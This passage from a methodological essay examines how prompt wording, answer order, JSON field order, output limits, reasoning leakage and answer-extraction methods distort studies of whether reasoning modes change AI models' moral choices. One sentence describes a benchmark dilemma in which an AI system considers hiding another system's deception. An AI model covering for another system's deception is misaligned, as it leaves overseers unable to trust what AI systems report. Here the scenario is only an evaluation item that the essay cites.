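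However, some of the pairs in Dickerson and colleagues' study differed only in drinking, and the models generally favoured the lighter drinker. So a difference in past behaviour is not enough by itself to make a model randomise. The change may be due to the newer prompt, which removes a medical reason to prefer one patient by stating that both have the same prospects, though the newer study also tested newer models.

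The models' written reasons support the fairness interpretation less strongly than they seem to. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 explanations from five models with thinking on. In 279 trials, the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still randomised, and in 97% of those explanations it acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness. But a keyword program assigned these labels, and Hosseini and colleagues concede that its broadest fairness labels apply almost automatically to an option that means deciding at random. The direct arm had no explanations, so this evidence can't show what thinking changed. Written reasons can also omit an effect of option order, as they did in *Tampered ML*.

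Other results fit avoidance better. In a follow-up with five models, Hosseini and colleagues changed the label of the third option. Models picked it in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly" and in 59.1% when it read "decline to choose". Declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney, so a belief in equal chances is a poor reason to choose it. The 20-point drop suggests that the lottery attracted some of the answers, but most remained without it. Declining could still reflect fairness, as the next best way to avoid discriminating when no lottery is available. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option every time under every label, which fits either account.

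The surrounding questions also affected how often models randomised. In the main test, the kidney decision appeared in the same prompt as the statement that judging Patient B by past behaviour would be unfair, which may have suggested an answer. When each question was asked alone, with no earlier cases in the conversation, randomising dropped from 83% to 64%. This 19-point drop is about three times the size of the thinking effect. These figures pool all 19 configurations, so they don't show whether thinking still increases randomising when the model sees only the kidney question.

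The models' unfairness ratings showed no clear pattern, though they should have risen with thinking if it had made the models more committed to equal treatment. In a related set of cases, thinking did make models hold Patient B more responsible for missing out on a transplant, by 0.56 points on a five-point scale. On balance, the results are evidence that many models tend not to penalise past behaviour when the medical prospects are equal, but much weaker evidence that thinking strengthens this tendency.

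A few further tests could separate the two explanations. The simplest is to offer "decide randomly" and "decline to choose" in the same question and rotate all the options through every position. A model that values equal chances should pick "decide randomly", while one that is avoiding the decision has no particular reason to prefer that over declining.

Another test is to state in the prompt that a fair coin toss has assigned the kidney to Patient B, then ask who should receive it. If the model endorsed the lottery, it should accept this result as readily as one in favour of Patient A. If it chooses Patient A or declines again, its earlier answer was not a commitment to the lottery.

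The researcher could also improve one patient's medical prospects in steps. An indifferent model should choose that patient as soon as there is any difference. A model that values equal chances might keep the lottery for small differences and give it up for large ones. A model avoiding the choice would keep randomising even when the other patient had almost no chance of surviving the operation.

Each test needs to run with thinking off and on, with the patients in both orders, and with the fairness question hidden from the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the obvious model to start with. If it still moves away from Patient A under those conditions, and accepts the coin's result whichever patient wins, thinking has changed what it favours. If it is just as willing to decline, thinking has mainly changed its willingness to choose.

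## Where the answer stands: order, wording and cut-off

In reply to the clinic dilemma, a model might write "B, because two lives matter more than a promise" or "Two lives matter more than a promise, so B." Both replies give the same choice and reason, but their order matters because a language model generates each token from the tokens before it. In the first reply, the model wrote B before the justification, so the written justification cannot have influenced the choice. In the second, the justification was already part of the text when the model computed the probability of B.

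Where the answer appears in a reply therefore determines how much written reasoning the model can use to choose it. But in a reasoning mode, the model writes notes before the whole visible reply, so it can use them even when the answer comes first.

| Reply format | What the choice can draw on, reasoning off | What the choice can draw on, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | Prompt | Prompt and notes |
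| Answer, then reasons | Prompt | Prompt and notes |
| Reasons, then answer | Prompt and visible reasons | Prompt, notes and visible reasons |

If the prompts in both arms ask for reasons before the answer, the direct arm also includes reasoning, so the study compares some reasoning with more reasoning.

### Answer first or reasons first

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* prompted models to respond to trolley-type dilemmas either by reasoning and then deciding, or by deciding and then giving their reasons. Models chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned first, but the reasons they gave were more deontological and less consequentialist than when they decided first. A researcher who scored the decisions would conclude that reasoning first makes models more consequentialist, while one who scored the reasons would conclude the opposite.

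The researchers suggest that a model that has to decide before giving reasons falls back on patterns from its training, such as associations with the age or sex of the people involved, and then justifies its choice on consequentialist grounds. They did not test this explanation. Either way, reasons written after a choice are poor evidence of what produced the choice.

A test of answer placement should use two prompts that differ only in whether the answer comes before or after the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of how models choose physical actions, compares two such prompts, with the same task description, answer format and scoring.

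Some value studies require the answer first. In the dilemmas where Mahajan and colleagues allowed "Equal" and "Depends", they told models to state their choice at the start of the response. A model running without a reasoning mode therefore had to pick a side or give a neutral answer before writing anything about the case. The same model might give more or fewer neutral answers if it could discuss the dilemma first.

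### Field order in a JSON form

Many researchers ask models to reply in JSON, which puts each part of the reply in a named field that a program can find. The model fills in the fields from top to bottom, so their order determines whether it reasons before or after it answers.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) uses mathematics problems and includes two prompts whose answer forms differ by one field. The form in the shortest prompt has only an "answer" field. The next has "reasoning", described as step-by-step reasoning, and then "answer". A model filling in the second form has to write out its steps before it answers, even with its reasoning mode off. In a value study, that extra field would turn the direct arm into a reasoning arm. Moving it below "answer" would make the arm direct again, although the finished form would contain the same information. Another prompt in *Capacity, Not Format*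 has the model solve the problem in prose before copying the solution into JSON, which helps to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the form.

Reasons-first forms are easy to adopt without noticing because they are a standard way to improve accuracy. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places a "thought" field before the answer in its forms for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis before giving a final judgement. This form suits a study of how models reason, but a comparison that used it with reasoning off and on would have no direct-answer condition, because the model would write out reasoning before answering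 in both.

The wording of the fields can also steer the answer. The four-step form avoids words such as "duties" and "consequences" so that the prompt does not suggest a moral theory. The researchers still considered whether "multiple perspectives" might lead the model to weigh costs and benefits.

Software can reverse the field order a researcher chose. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) reports that an older version of Outlines, a program that forces a model's output to fit a given form, sorted fields alphabetically. A form that put "reasoning" before "answer" would therefore have collected the answer first. The team avoided this by naming the fields "1_reasoning" and "2_answer". Newer versions of Outlines don't need the numbers, but it is still worth checking field order in the raw replies as well as in the form.

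### Different instructions for each arm

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar report that reasoning makes models' preferences more coherent. The study is a useful test case because the effect is large for some models and because models were given different instructions with and without reasoning.

The researchers tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when one option gets better. A model that prefers a decent generator to some other benefit should also prefer an excellent generator to that benefit. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement running from least to most desirable. They paired every version with each of 30 fixed comparison statements and asked the model which state of the world it preferred, ten times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves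 per model.

The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth were 48%. A second measure, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks whether the individual choices show a statistically reliable trend across the seven steps, even if the win rate dips slightly.

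Six models ran in both modes. The last column gives the maximum output length in the reasoning arm, while the limit in the direct arm was 10 tokens for every model.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, off → on | Change in points | Curves with a reliable trend, off → on | Output limit, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | +32.9 | 86.1% → 76.8% | 150 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | +20.2 | 82.3% → 70.0% | 150 |
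| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | +17.3 | 77.2% → 66.3% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | +4.1 | 63.5% → 58.0% | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | +2.1 | 89.6% → 74.3% | 3,000 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | −8.8 | 79.1% → 75.8% | 3,000 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less incoherent when they have time to reason, and that reasoning seems to matter more than size. GPT-5.4-Nano with reasoning did score higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 without it. But all the large gains are in one family of models. The other three lost an average of 0.9 points, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from the second-highest score of any configuration to well below Claude Opus 4.6.

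The direct prompt asked for only a letter, while the reasoning prompt told the model to take its time and mark its final answer. The output limit also differed. The gains might come from the reasoning setting, or the models might have become more coherent even with reasoning off if the prompt had let them explain themselves first. Separating these explanations would require running each prompt with each setting.

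The study's comparisons between models in the same arm are sounder, because those models received the same prompt. GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 in both arms, which is evidence that coherence does not simply grow with size.

A small experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests how much the wording of a reasoning prompt can matter. It used 100 two-choice questions from ETHICS, a set of moral judgements with an answer key. An early prompt that made the model challenge its first argument and then reconsider lowered accuracy to about 30%. After the experimenter softened this prompt and another that asked the model to play devil's advocate, accuracy was around 60–70%.

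Guessing would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common, so a score of 30% suggests that the first wording pushed the model to abandon correct answers. The experiment covered one model and gave only rough figures, and "take your time" is much milder than telling the model to attack its own argument. Even so, a researcher who compared the harsh prompt with a direct one would have concluded that reasoning badly damages moral judgement.

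### Flat curves and the coherence score

The monotonicity score counts a flat curve as a pass, so a model can score 100% without responding to the ladder. A model that always rejects the ladder statement has a win rate of 0% at all seven steps and passes. A model that always answers A also passes, because each statement comes first in half the runs and the win rate is therefore 50% at every step. A model that picks at random doesn't respond to the ladder either, but only about 0.2% of its curves would pass, because chance moves its win rates above and below 50%.

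Reasoning could therefore raise the score just by making choices more repeatable. Random noise was probably small in the direct arm, because the temperature was set to 0, and at that setting a model nearly always gives the same answer to an identical prompt. But a model's choice between two almost tied options can still flip when the wording changes slightly from one step to the next. If reasoning makes the model choose more consistently between such options, the dips disappear whether or not the model has become more sensitive to what the ladder varies.

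The results fit this explanation fairly well. The share of curves with a reliable trend fell with reasoning in all six models, but it should have risen if reasoning had made them more sensitive to the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues point out the fall in the three GPT-5.4 models. They also note that the average curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest monotonicity score, are notably flat in both modes.

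Flatness cannot explain all of GPT-5.4-Nano's 32.9-point gain on the monotonicity test, though. A curve that passes both tests is stronger evidence of coherence, because it rises reliably and never dips. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% of the model's curves can pass both, because only 25.3% pass the monotonicity test. With reasoning on, 58.2% pass the monotonicity test and 76.8% pass the trend test. These add up to 135%, so at least 35% must pass both. At least 9.7 points of the gain must therefore come from curves with a reliable trend. For the other five models, the same calculation allows either a rise or a fall in the share of curves that pass both tests.

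The researchers also tested whether position on the ladder helps predict choices held back from the analysis. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. AUC rose with reasoning in all six models; for GPT-5.4-Nano, it rose from 0.854 to 0.943. But firmer choices are easier to predict in general. When the researchers shuffled the ladder steps, which removes any information about position, GPT-5.4-Nano's AUC still rose from 0.615 to 0.679.

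A flat curve isn't a sign of incoherence either, because a model that strongly prefers saving a species to owning a generator should choose the species however good the generator is. More flat curves could mean that reasoning brings out firm priorities of this kind, but they cannot show that the model responds more consistently to improvements in an option, which is what the ladders were meant to test.

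### Output limits meant for one-word answers

The three models with large gains in the table also have the tightest output limits. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the output limit covers both the hidden notes and the visible reply. The notes can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and the guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for both when developers start experimenting. A run that reaches the limit is marked "incomplete" and may have no visible text. A user describes such replies, which contained reasoning but no message, in *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

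With reasoning effort set to "high" and limits of 150 or 200 tokens, GPT-5.4 models may often have reached the limit before finishing an answer. Ajayi and colleagues excluded responses that their program could not read, and their results tables give no valid-answer rates, so the number of cut-off runs is unknown. That number may have been small, because OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens on simple tasks. But GPT-5.4 did write much more with reasoning on, since the cost of its runs rose from $61.70 to $592.82.

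If the limit did cut off many runs, the remaining answers would come mostly from comparisons the model settled quickly. It probably had a clear preference in these, so losing the rest could make the curves smoother. Each curve would also be based on fewer choices, which would make a reliable trend harder to detect. That might explain some of the fall in reliable trends among the GPT-5.4 models, but not the fall in the three models with a limit of 3,000 tokens, unless their runs were also cut off.

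Experiments that include the cut-off runs show that the effect can be large. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same output limit with reasoning off and on, using 1,319 school mathematics problems. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with it on, and 98.6% of the reasoning responses hit the limit. The few that finished were all correct. Accuracy with reasoning on caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Using the same limit for both arms therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, and different limits are harmless as long as neither arm reaches its limit.

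The researchers also had a program search the unfinished responses for an answer and take the last number in the text if it found nothing better. On a moral dilemma, the equivalent would be to record whichever option appeared last in the notes, even though the model was still comparing the two sides. This is worse than a missing answer because it would be counted as valid, so the valid-answer rate wouldn't reveal the error.

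*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a false result from a question closer to a forced choice. The question is about a trip to a car wash, and the wrong answer is to walk, since the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning arm committed to the wrong answer in 45–95% of runs, depending on the prompt, and reasoning appeared to help. But the researchers read the 35 reasoning runs that had committed to no answer and found that 31 had stopped in the middle of their notes. They reran the whole arm with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none of the 210 runs was cut off. The wrong answer now appeared in 85–100% of runs, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

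An error of this kind is easier to spot when the questions have right answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on school mathematics problems where it normally gets about 92%. That implausible score led to the discovery that a reasoning mode had been left on by mistake and an output limit had cut off the notes. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so a distorted result can look as plausible as the true one. Suppose that in the clinic case the model favours B in 60 of 100 runs in both arms, but notes that end in B are longer because the model has to justify breaking a promise. If the limit cuts off 25 of the B runs and 5 of the A runs, B's share of the valid answers is 50% instead of 60%.

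Short limits are common in value research because they work well for models that answer directly. Mahajan and colleagues took their 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, which Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) created in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* to reveal the priorities of AI models. In one, an AI system must decide whether to hide another system's deception to protect promising medical research. The prompt tells the model to choose one action "and nothing else", and to answer "Action 1" or "Action 2".

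The paper gives this prompt and a temperature of 0 where the model allows it, but no output limit. The code, which Nottingham quotes in *How to get your LM to give strict, short, decisive outputs*, sets the limit at 16 tokens for models with "gpt" in their name and 5 for all others. It accepts only replies that begin with "Action 1" or "Action 2" and records anything else as "NA". Nottingham lists 24 models on which the recipe works, but warns that reasoning models need hundreds of tokens. If the notes count towards the limit, a reasoning model could not finish even its first sentence of notes in 5 tokens, and adding a reasoning arm without changing the code would produce a column of missing answers.

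Chiu and colleagues must have used other limits when they tested reasoning effort themselves, because they allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 up to 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 reasoning tokens. They ranked 16 values by how often each model chose actions that those values supported. The rankings changed little with effort, and they concluded that values do not depend on it. They used one standard prompt for all models, which avoids the main problem in *Incoherent Values?*.

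However, the three levels only set upper limits on reasoning, so a model that settles a dilemma in 800 tokens does the same amount at every level. Many individual choices could also change without altering the ranking. The result is therefore evidence that raising the limit makes little difference to the overall priorities of a model that is already reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the effect of turning reasoning on.

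*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the two arms only if they produce readable answers at similar rates, which is a sensible minimum. It reports both the answer rate and the share of cut-off runs for each model. Even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, longer reasoning reached the limit more often. The study also found Gemma 3 models that finished a multiple-choice question but gave a calculated value instead of an option letter, so a missing answer does not always mean the reply was cut off. Long replies cause further problems for extraction rules even when complete.

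### Reasoning that leaks into the direct arm

The direct arm can have the opposite problem, when a model reasons even with its reasoning mode off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the switch works in Qwen3. With reasoning on, the model writes its notes between two markers and then answers. With reasoning off, the software inserts an empty pair of markers, as if the notes were already finished. This discourages further reasoning, but the model can still work through the problem in its visible reply, which researchers call leakage.

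*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured it by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. The table gives the average tokens per response on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME24) and one of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
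|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| AIME24 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" suggest that a model is checking its work. They appeared 646 times in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH500 with reasoning off, 83,703 times with reasoning on, and never in the older model's responses. An LLM judge also found visible reasoning in 92–100% of the reasoning-off responses from three Qwen3 models.

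These figures probably overstate the problem for value studies. The mathematics prompt printed in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so the model shows some of its working because it was told to. A prompt for a single letter leaves much less room for working. Other differences between the two generations of Qwen may also explain part of the difference in length.

Leakage can also occur with few of the words, such as "wait", that usually signal reasoning. In *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME24 with reasoning off, but only 0.17 such words per answer, compared with 98.35 with reasoning on. A search for these words would miss most of this reasoning. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, the same model averaged 484 tokens with reasoning off, far more than it takes to name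 an option. Choosing a model without a reasoning mode does not solve the problem, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was released as non-thinking, averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME24.

The study proposes giving the model separate weights for each mode in part of its network. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this reduced words like "wait" from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer on AIME24 and roughly halved response length, to 4,101 tokens. In the improved mode, the model still works through hard problems at length.

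Further training can make leakage worse. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with reasoning off, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words that suggest checking rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. The researchers then replaced the small part of the trained model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes with values from the original model, and 75% of the improvement disappeared.

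Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar pattern across three models and three training methods. They measured how far training had moved a model's internal activity with reasoning off towards its activity with reasoning on, then reversed that movement while the model answered. In nine trained versions, this removed between 42% and 79% of the gain in accuracy. "Reasoning off" may therefore mean something different in two releases of the same model if the developer trained that mode further in between.

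Leakage usually makes the effect of reasoning look too small. Suppose reasoning moves the clinic model from 60% to 75% in favour of B, but the model also reasons in half of its direct runs, with the same effect. The direct result is then 67.5%, so the measured shift is 7.5 points instead of 15. The 10-token limit in *Incoherent Values?* allows little reasoning in direct replies, but a reply that began with several sentences of reasoning would be cut off before its answer and counted as missing.

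## Reading the answer: text-matching rules, token probabilities and LLM judges

The researcher has to extract a choice from each reply. This is easy in a direct arm where every reply is a single letter. A reply written after reasoning may mention both options, switch from one option to the other partway through, or name the chosen action without its letter. Extraction errors are therefore probably more common in the reasoning arm.

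### One reply and four text-matching rules

Suppose that a model gives this reply to the clinic dilemma, where option A is to keep the promise and option B is to treat the other two patients:

"A promise to a dying patient matters a great deal. If nothing else did, the answer is A. But two people can live instead of one. Answer: B. I would go back to option A only if half a night of treatment might not be enough for either of them."

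A human reader would say that the model chose B. Of four common text-matching rules, only one agrees.

| Rule | Text it matches | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| First standalone capital A or B | "A promise" | A |
| Letter after "answer is" | "the answer is A" | A |
| Letter after "Answer:" | "Answer: B" | B |
| Last standalone capital A or B | "option A" | A |

The first-match rule reads the English article "a" as option A. The last-match rule is wrong only because the model wrote one more sentence. Even the "Answer:" rule may find nothing if the model puts asterisks around the word to make it bold.

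Text-matching rules also misread real replies. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five answer-reading rules to replies from five open reasoning models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. In one reply from Qwen3-32B, a strict rule that looked for phrases such as "the answer is" found nothing. A broader version took an answer from the reasoning notes and missed the final one. A rule that took the last match recorded C, which was a unit of measurement in the text of the chosen option. Only a rule that looked for a letter in parentheses read the answer correctly.

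The choice of rule changed how often each letter appeared in the results and which model came first. Under the strict rule, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 15.3% to 72.1% depending on the rule. Much of that range comes from replies in which a rule found no answer, which Jo and colleagues counted as wrong. A value study would usually drop those replies, so a strict rule would distort its results less, unless the dropped replies favoured one option.

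### How often the rules fail

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, report how often each of four rules supplied the answer on MMLU-Pro. They told 13 models to reason step by step and finish with "the answer is", followed by the full text of the chosen option. Their program tried the rules in order:

1. Take the text after the last "answer is".
2. Take the text after the last "Answer:".
3. Look for the exact wording of one of the options.
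4. Take the last sentence of the reply.

A small language model then compared the extracted text with every option and recorded the closest match. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of replies each rule handled.

| Model | "answer is" | "Answer:" | Option wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
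| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.57 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Most models satisfied the main rule in more than 95% of replies. The two DeepSeek models, both trained to reason, did so in only 73% and 84%. Nowak and colleagues read the failures and found that most came from formatting problems such as missing spaces.

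Their program discarded almost none of these replies, because the last-sentence rule nearly always returns an answer. For one DeepSeek model, 17% of the recorded answers were whichever option most resembled the final sentence. The rule makes a reasonable guess on science questions, where the last sentence usually states the conclusion. On the clinic reply above, it would probably record A. It would also assign a letter to a reply that ends "Both choices are defensible", since one option always has the highest similarity score, so the valid-answer rate would still be close to 100%.

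A rule can also misread a model's answer when the model uses the required marker. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) prompted 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. It separated parsing failures, where the rule finds no answer, from matching failures, where the rule finds an answer but does not recognise that it matches the correct one. On multiple-choice questions, the rule understated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, of which parsing failures accounted for only 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 23.3 and 0.9 points. The rule did not understate Gemma 3 27B's accuracy.

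A program that accepts only an exact "B" would not recognize the reply "Final answer: B, treat the two patients". In a value study, it might then discard the reply or, if it counts everything except "B" as A, record the opposite choice.

Parsing failures varied more with the task. Mid-sized and large models had almost none on multiple-choice questions. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the rule failed to extract an answer from more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen3-32B's. A value study that uses a forced choice between lettered options is much closer to the multiple-choice tests, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to its failure rate.

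None of these results compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) come closer by testing related models from Microsoft's Phi family. They asked the models to put the answer to an arithmetic problem in a LaTeX box. Phi-4 did so 97.5% of the time, Phi-4-reasoning 96.2% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus 88.9%. The rate was 95.0% for Phi-4-mini and 89.6% for its reasoning version. A rule that accepts only boxed answers would lose more replies from the reasoning models, by between 1 and 9 points. Srivastava and colleagues avoided most of that loss by also looking for phrases such as "The answer is", then checking code blocks and finally the last line, which raised successful extraction to 98.7% overall.

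### Token probabilities

A researcher can avoid text-matching by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. The program sends the prompt and compares P(A) with P(B) before the model writes anything. It can then record either the more probable letter or A's share of the two probabilities, P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

The choice between these two records matters if the reasoning arm uses sampled replies. Suppose that the model gives B a probability of 0.60 and A 0.40 in the direct arm, and that it writes B in 60 of 100 replies in the reasoning arm. If the researcher records only the more probable letter in the direct arm, B gets 100% there and 60% in the reasoning arm. The results then show a 40-point fall in support for B, although the model's preference hasn't changed. Recording the probabilities instead gives 60% in both arms.

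The method does not carry over directly to the reasoning arm. As with the completeness index, the researcher has to read the probabilities where the visible answer begins, and by then the notes may already contain a decision. If they end "so I should treat the two patients", the model may give B a probability of 0.98, which mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion.

To get a figure comparable with the direct arm's 0.60, the researcher has to generate many sets of notes and average the results. Suppose that 6 sets in 10 lead to a probability of 0.98 for B and the other 4 lead to 0.03. The average is

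0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60.

A researcher who generated only one set of notes would get 98% or 3%, and might conclude that reasoning had made the model far more decisive. Researchers also need a text-matching rule to find where the letter should appear, because the visible answer may begin with a word like "Both" or "After".

### When probabilities and written answers disagree

Even without reasoning, the most probable first letter may not be the choice the model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this on six chat models. They took 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys, asked each one ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the most probable option letter with the answer in the text. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13.3% for the 70B version.

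Refusals explain a large part of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half of the opinion questions, but a program can always find the more probable of two letters, even when the model refuses. The model also refused every question in a set of moral questions in MMLU, so its written answers scored zero, while its token probabilities still produced a score. In a study of values, using token probabilities would record moral choices that the model never made.

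The prompt also influenced the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt included a sample question that ended "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers stayed more evenly spread among the letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) then tested how well each kind of answer held up under superficial changes to the question. Written answers were more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text. In that model, the two were about equally robust.

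These models date from 2023. Buchanan and Foster measured high completeness scores, which suggest that most newer models start their answer with a letter when prompted for one, so the rates of disagreement are probably much lower now. The problem with refusals remains because it comes from the method and would affect any model that refuses.

### Different readers for the two arms

Some comparisons read the direct arm by token probabilities and the reasoning arm by text-matching. Jo and colleagues did this in a preliminary test of whether reasoning improves accuracy on MMLU. They also tried reading the reasoning arm by a method they call answer regeneration. The program gives the model its original prompt and its whole reply, adds the word "Answer:", and, with reasoning off, reads the probabilities of the option letters. Combining the two sets of results shows how much the measured benefit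 of reasoning depends on how the answers are read. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning off, probabilities | Reasoning on, best rule | Gain | Reasoning on, regeneration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 | 87.1 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | +8.1 | 85.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | +9.9 | 83.3 | +11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | +11.8 | 68.8 | +15.8 |
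| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | +11.4 | 80.7 | +14.5 |

For Qwen3-32B, the gain from reasoning more than doubles when the answer-reading method changes. The rules column uses the best rule for each model, so a less careful choice of rule would have given a smaller gain or a loss.

Regeneration seems to read the reply accurately, at least on factual questions. Jo and colleagues had people check 300 replies on which regeneration and the rules disagreed, and the people agreed with regeneration far more often. It also works when a different model reads the reply. Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model that could not have answered most of the questions itself, reached 86.9% when reading Qwen3-32B's replies, almost the same as the 87.1% reached when Qwen3-32B read its own. The final step must therefore have relied almost entirely on the reasoning already in the replies.

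On a moral dilemma, the extra step could produce an answer that the reply didn't give. If the reply ends in a hedge or a refusal, the word "Answer:" still makes the model pick a letter, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that models refuse less often when the format calls for a letter. The letter may also reflect a preference for a certain position in the list of options. Regeneration is safer for replies that already state a choice, with hedges and refusals counted separately beforehand.

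### What an LLM judge sees

An LLM judge can recognise "I would treat the two patients" as a choice of B, which none of the four rules in the clinic example can do. Its accuracy depends partly on how much of the reply the researcher shows it.

Showing the judge only the visible answer keeps it from confusing a passing thought in the model's reasoning with the final choice. Showing the reasoning as well can change the classification. In AbstentionBench, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also saw the reasoning. Some researchers show the judge only the end of the reply. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) first looked for a boxed answer or the word "Answer:". If that failed, they gave a judge the problem, the correct answer and the last 20 tokens of the reply, and asked whether the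 correct answer was there.

Showing the judge only the last 20 tokens of a reply saves money, and it suits mathematics, where a reply normally ends with the result. In the clinic reply, however, those tokens all come from the closing sentence, which names only option A. A judge that saw nothing else could easily record the wrong choice, and a longer extract would prevent that mistake.

Using a judge only when a rule finds nothing also leaves many errors in place. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with a small judge they had trained to compare answers. On multiple-choice questions, the rule alone agreed with the reference labels 88.8% of the time, the rule with the judge as a fallback 90.5%, and the judge alone 97.7%. The fallback added little because most of the rule's errors were matching failures, where the rule had found an answer and the program therefore never consulted the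 judge.

Judges can also record a choice that the model did not make. The reply "Both courses are defensible, though it is hard to ignore two lives" is a hedge, but a judge that may return only A or B has to pick one, and the last clause points to B. Suppose the reasoning arm contains 48 replies that choose B, 32 that choose A and 20 hedges like this one, so B's share of the valid answers is 60%. If the judge records 15 of the hedges as B and leaves out the other 5, B gets 63 of 95 answers, or 66%. The apparent valid-answer rate also rises from 80% to 95%, which makes the data look better than they are.

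The remedy is to give the judge a category for replies that make no choice. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used such a category in *LogicSkills*, and it changed their conclusion. They trained a small Llama model on two logic tasks and tested it on a third, choosing which of six conclusions followed from some premises. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. But the share of replies that chose any conclusion also fell, from 97.3% to 61.0%, and accuracy among those replies fell only slightly, from 37.7% to 35.0%. If the extractor had guessed a conclusion for every reply, the researchers would have blamed the model's logic for what was mainly a failure to finish with an answer.

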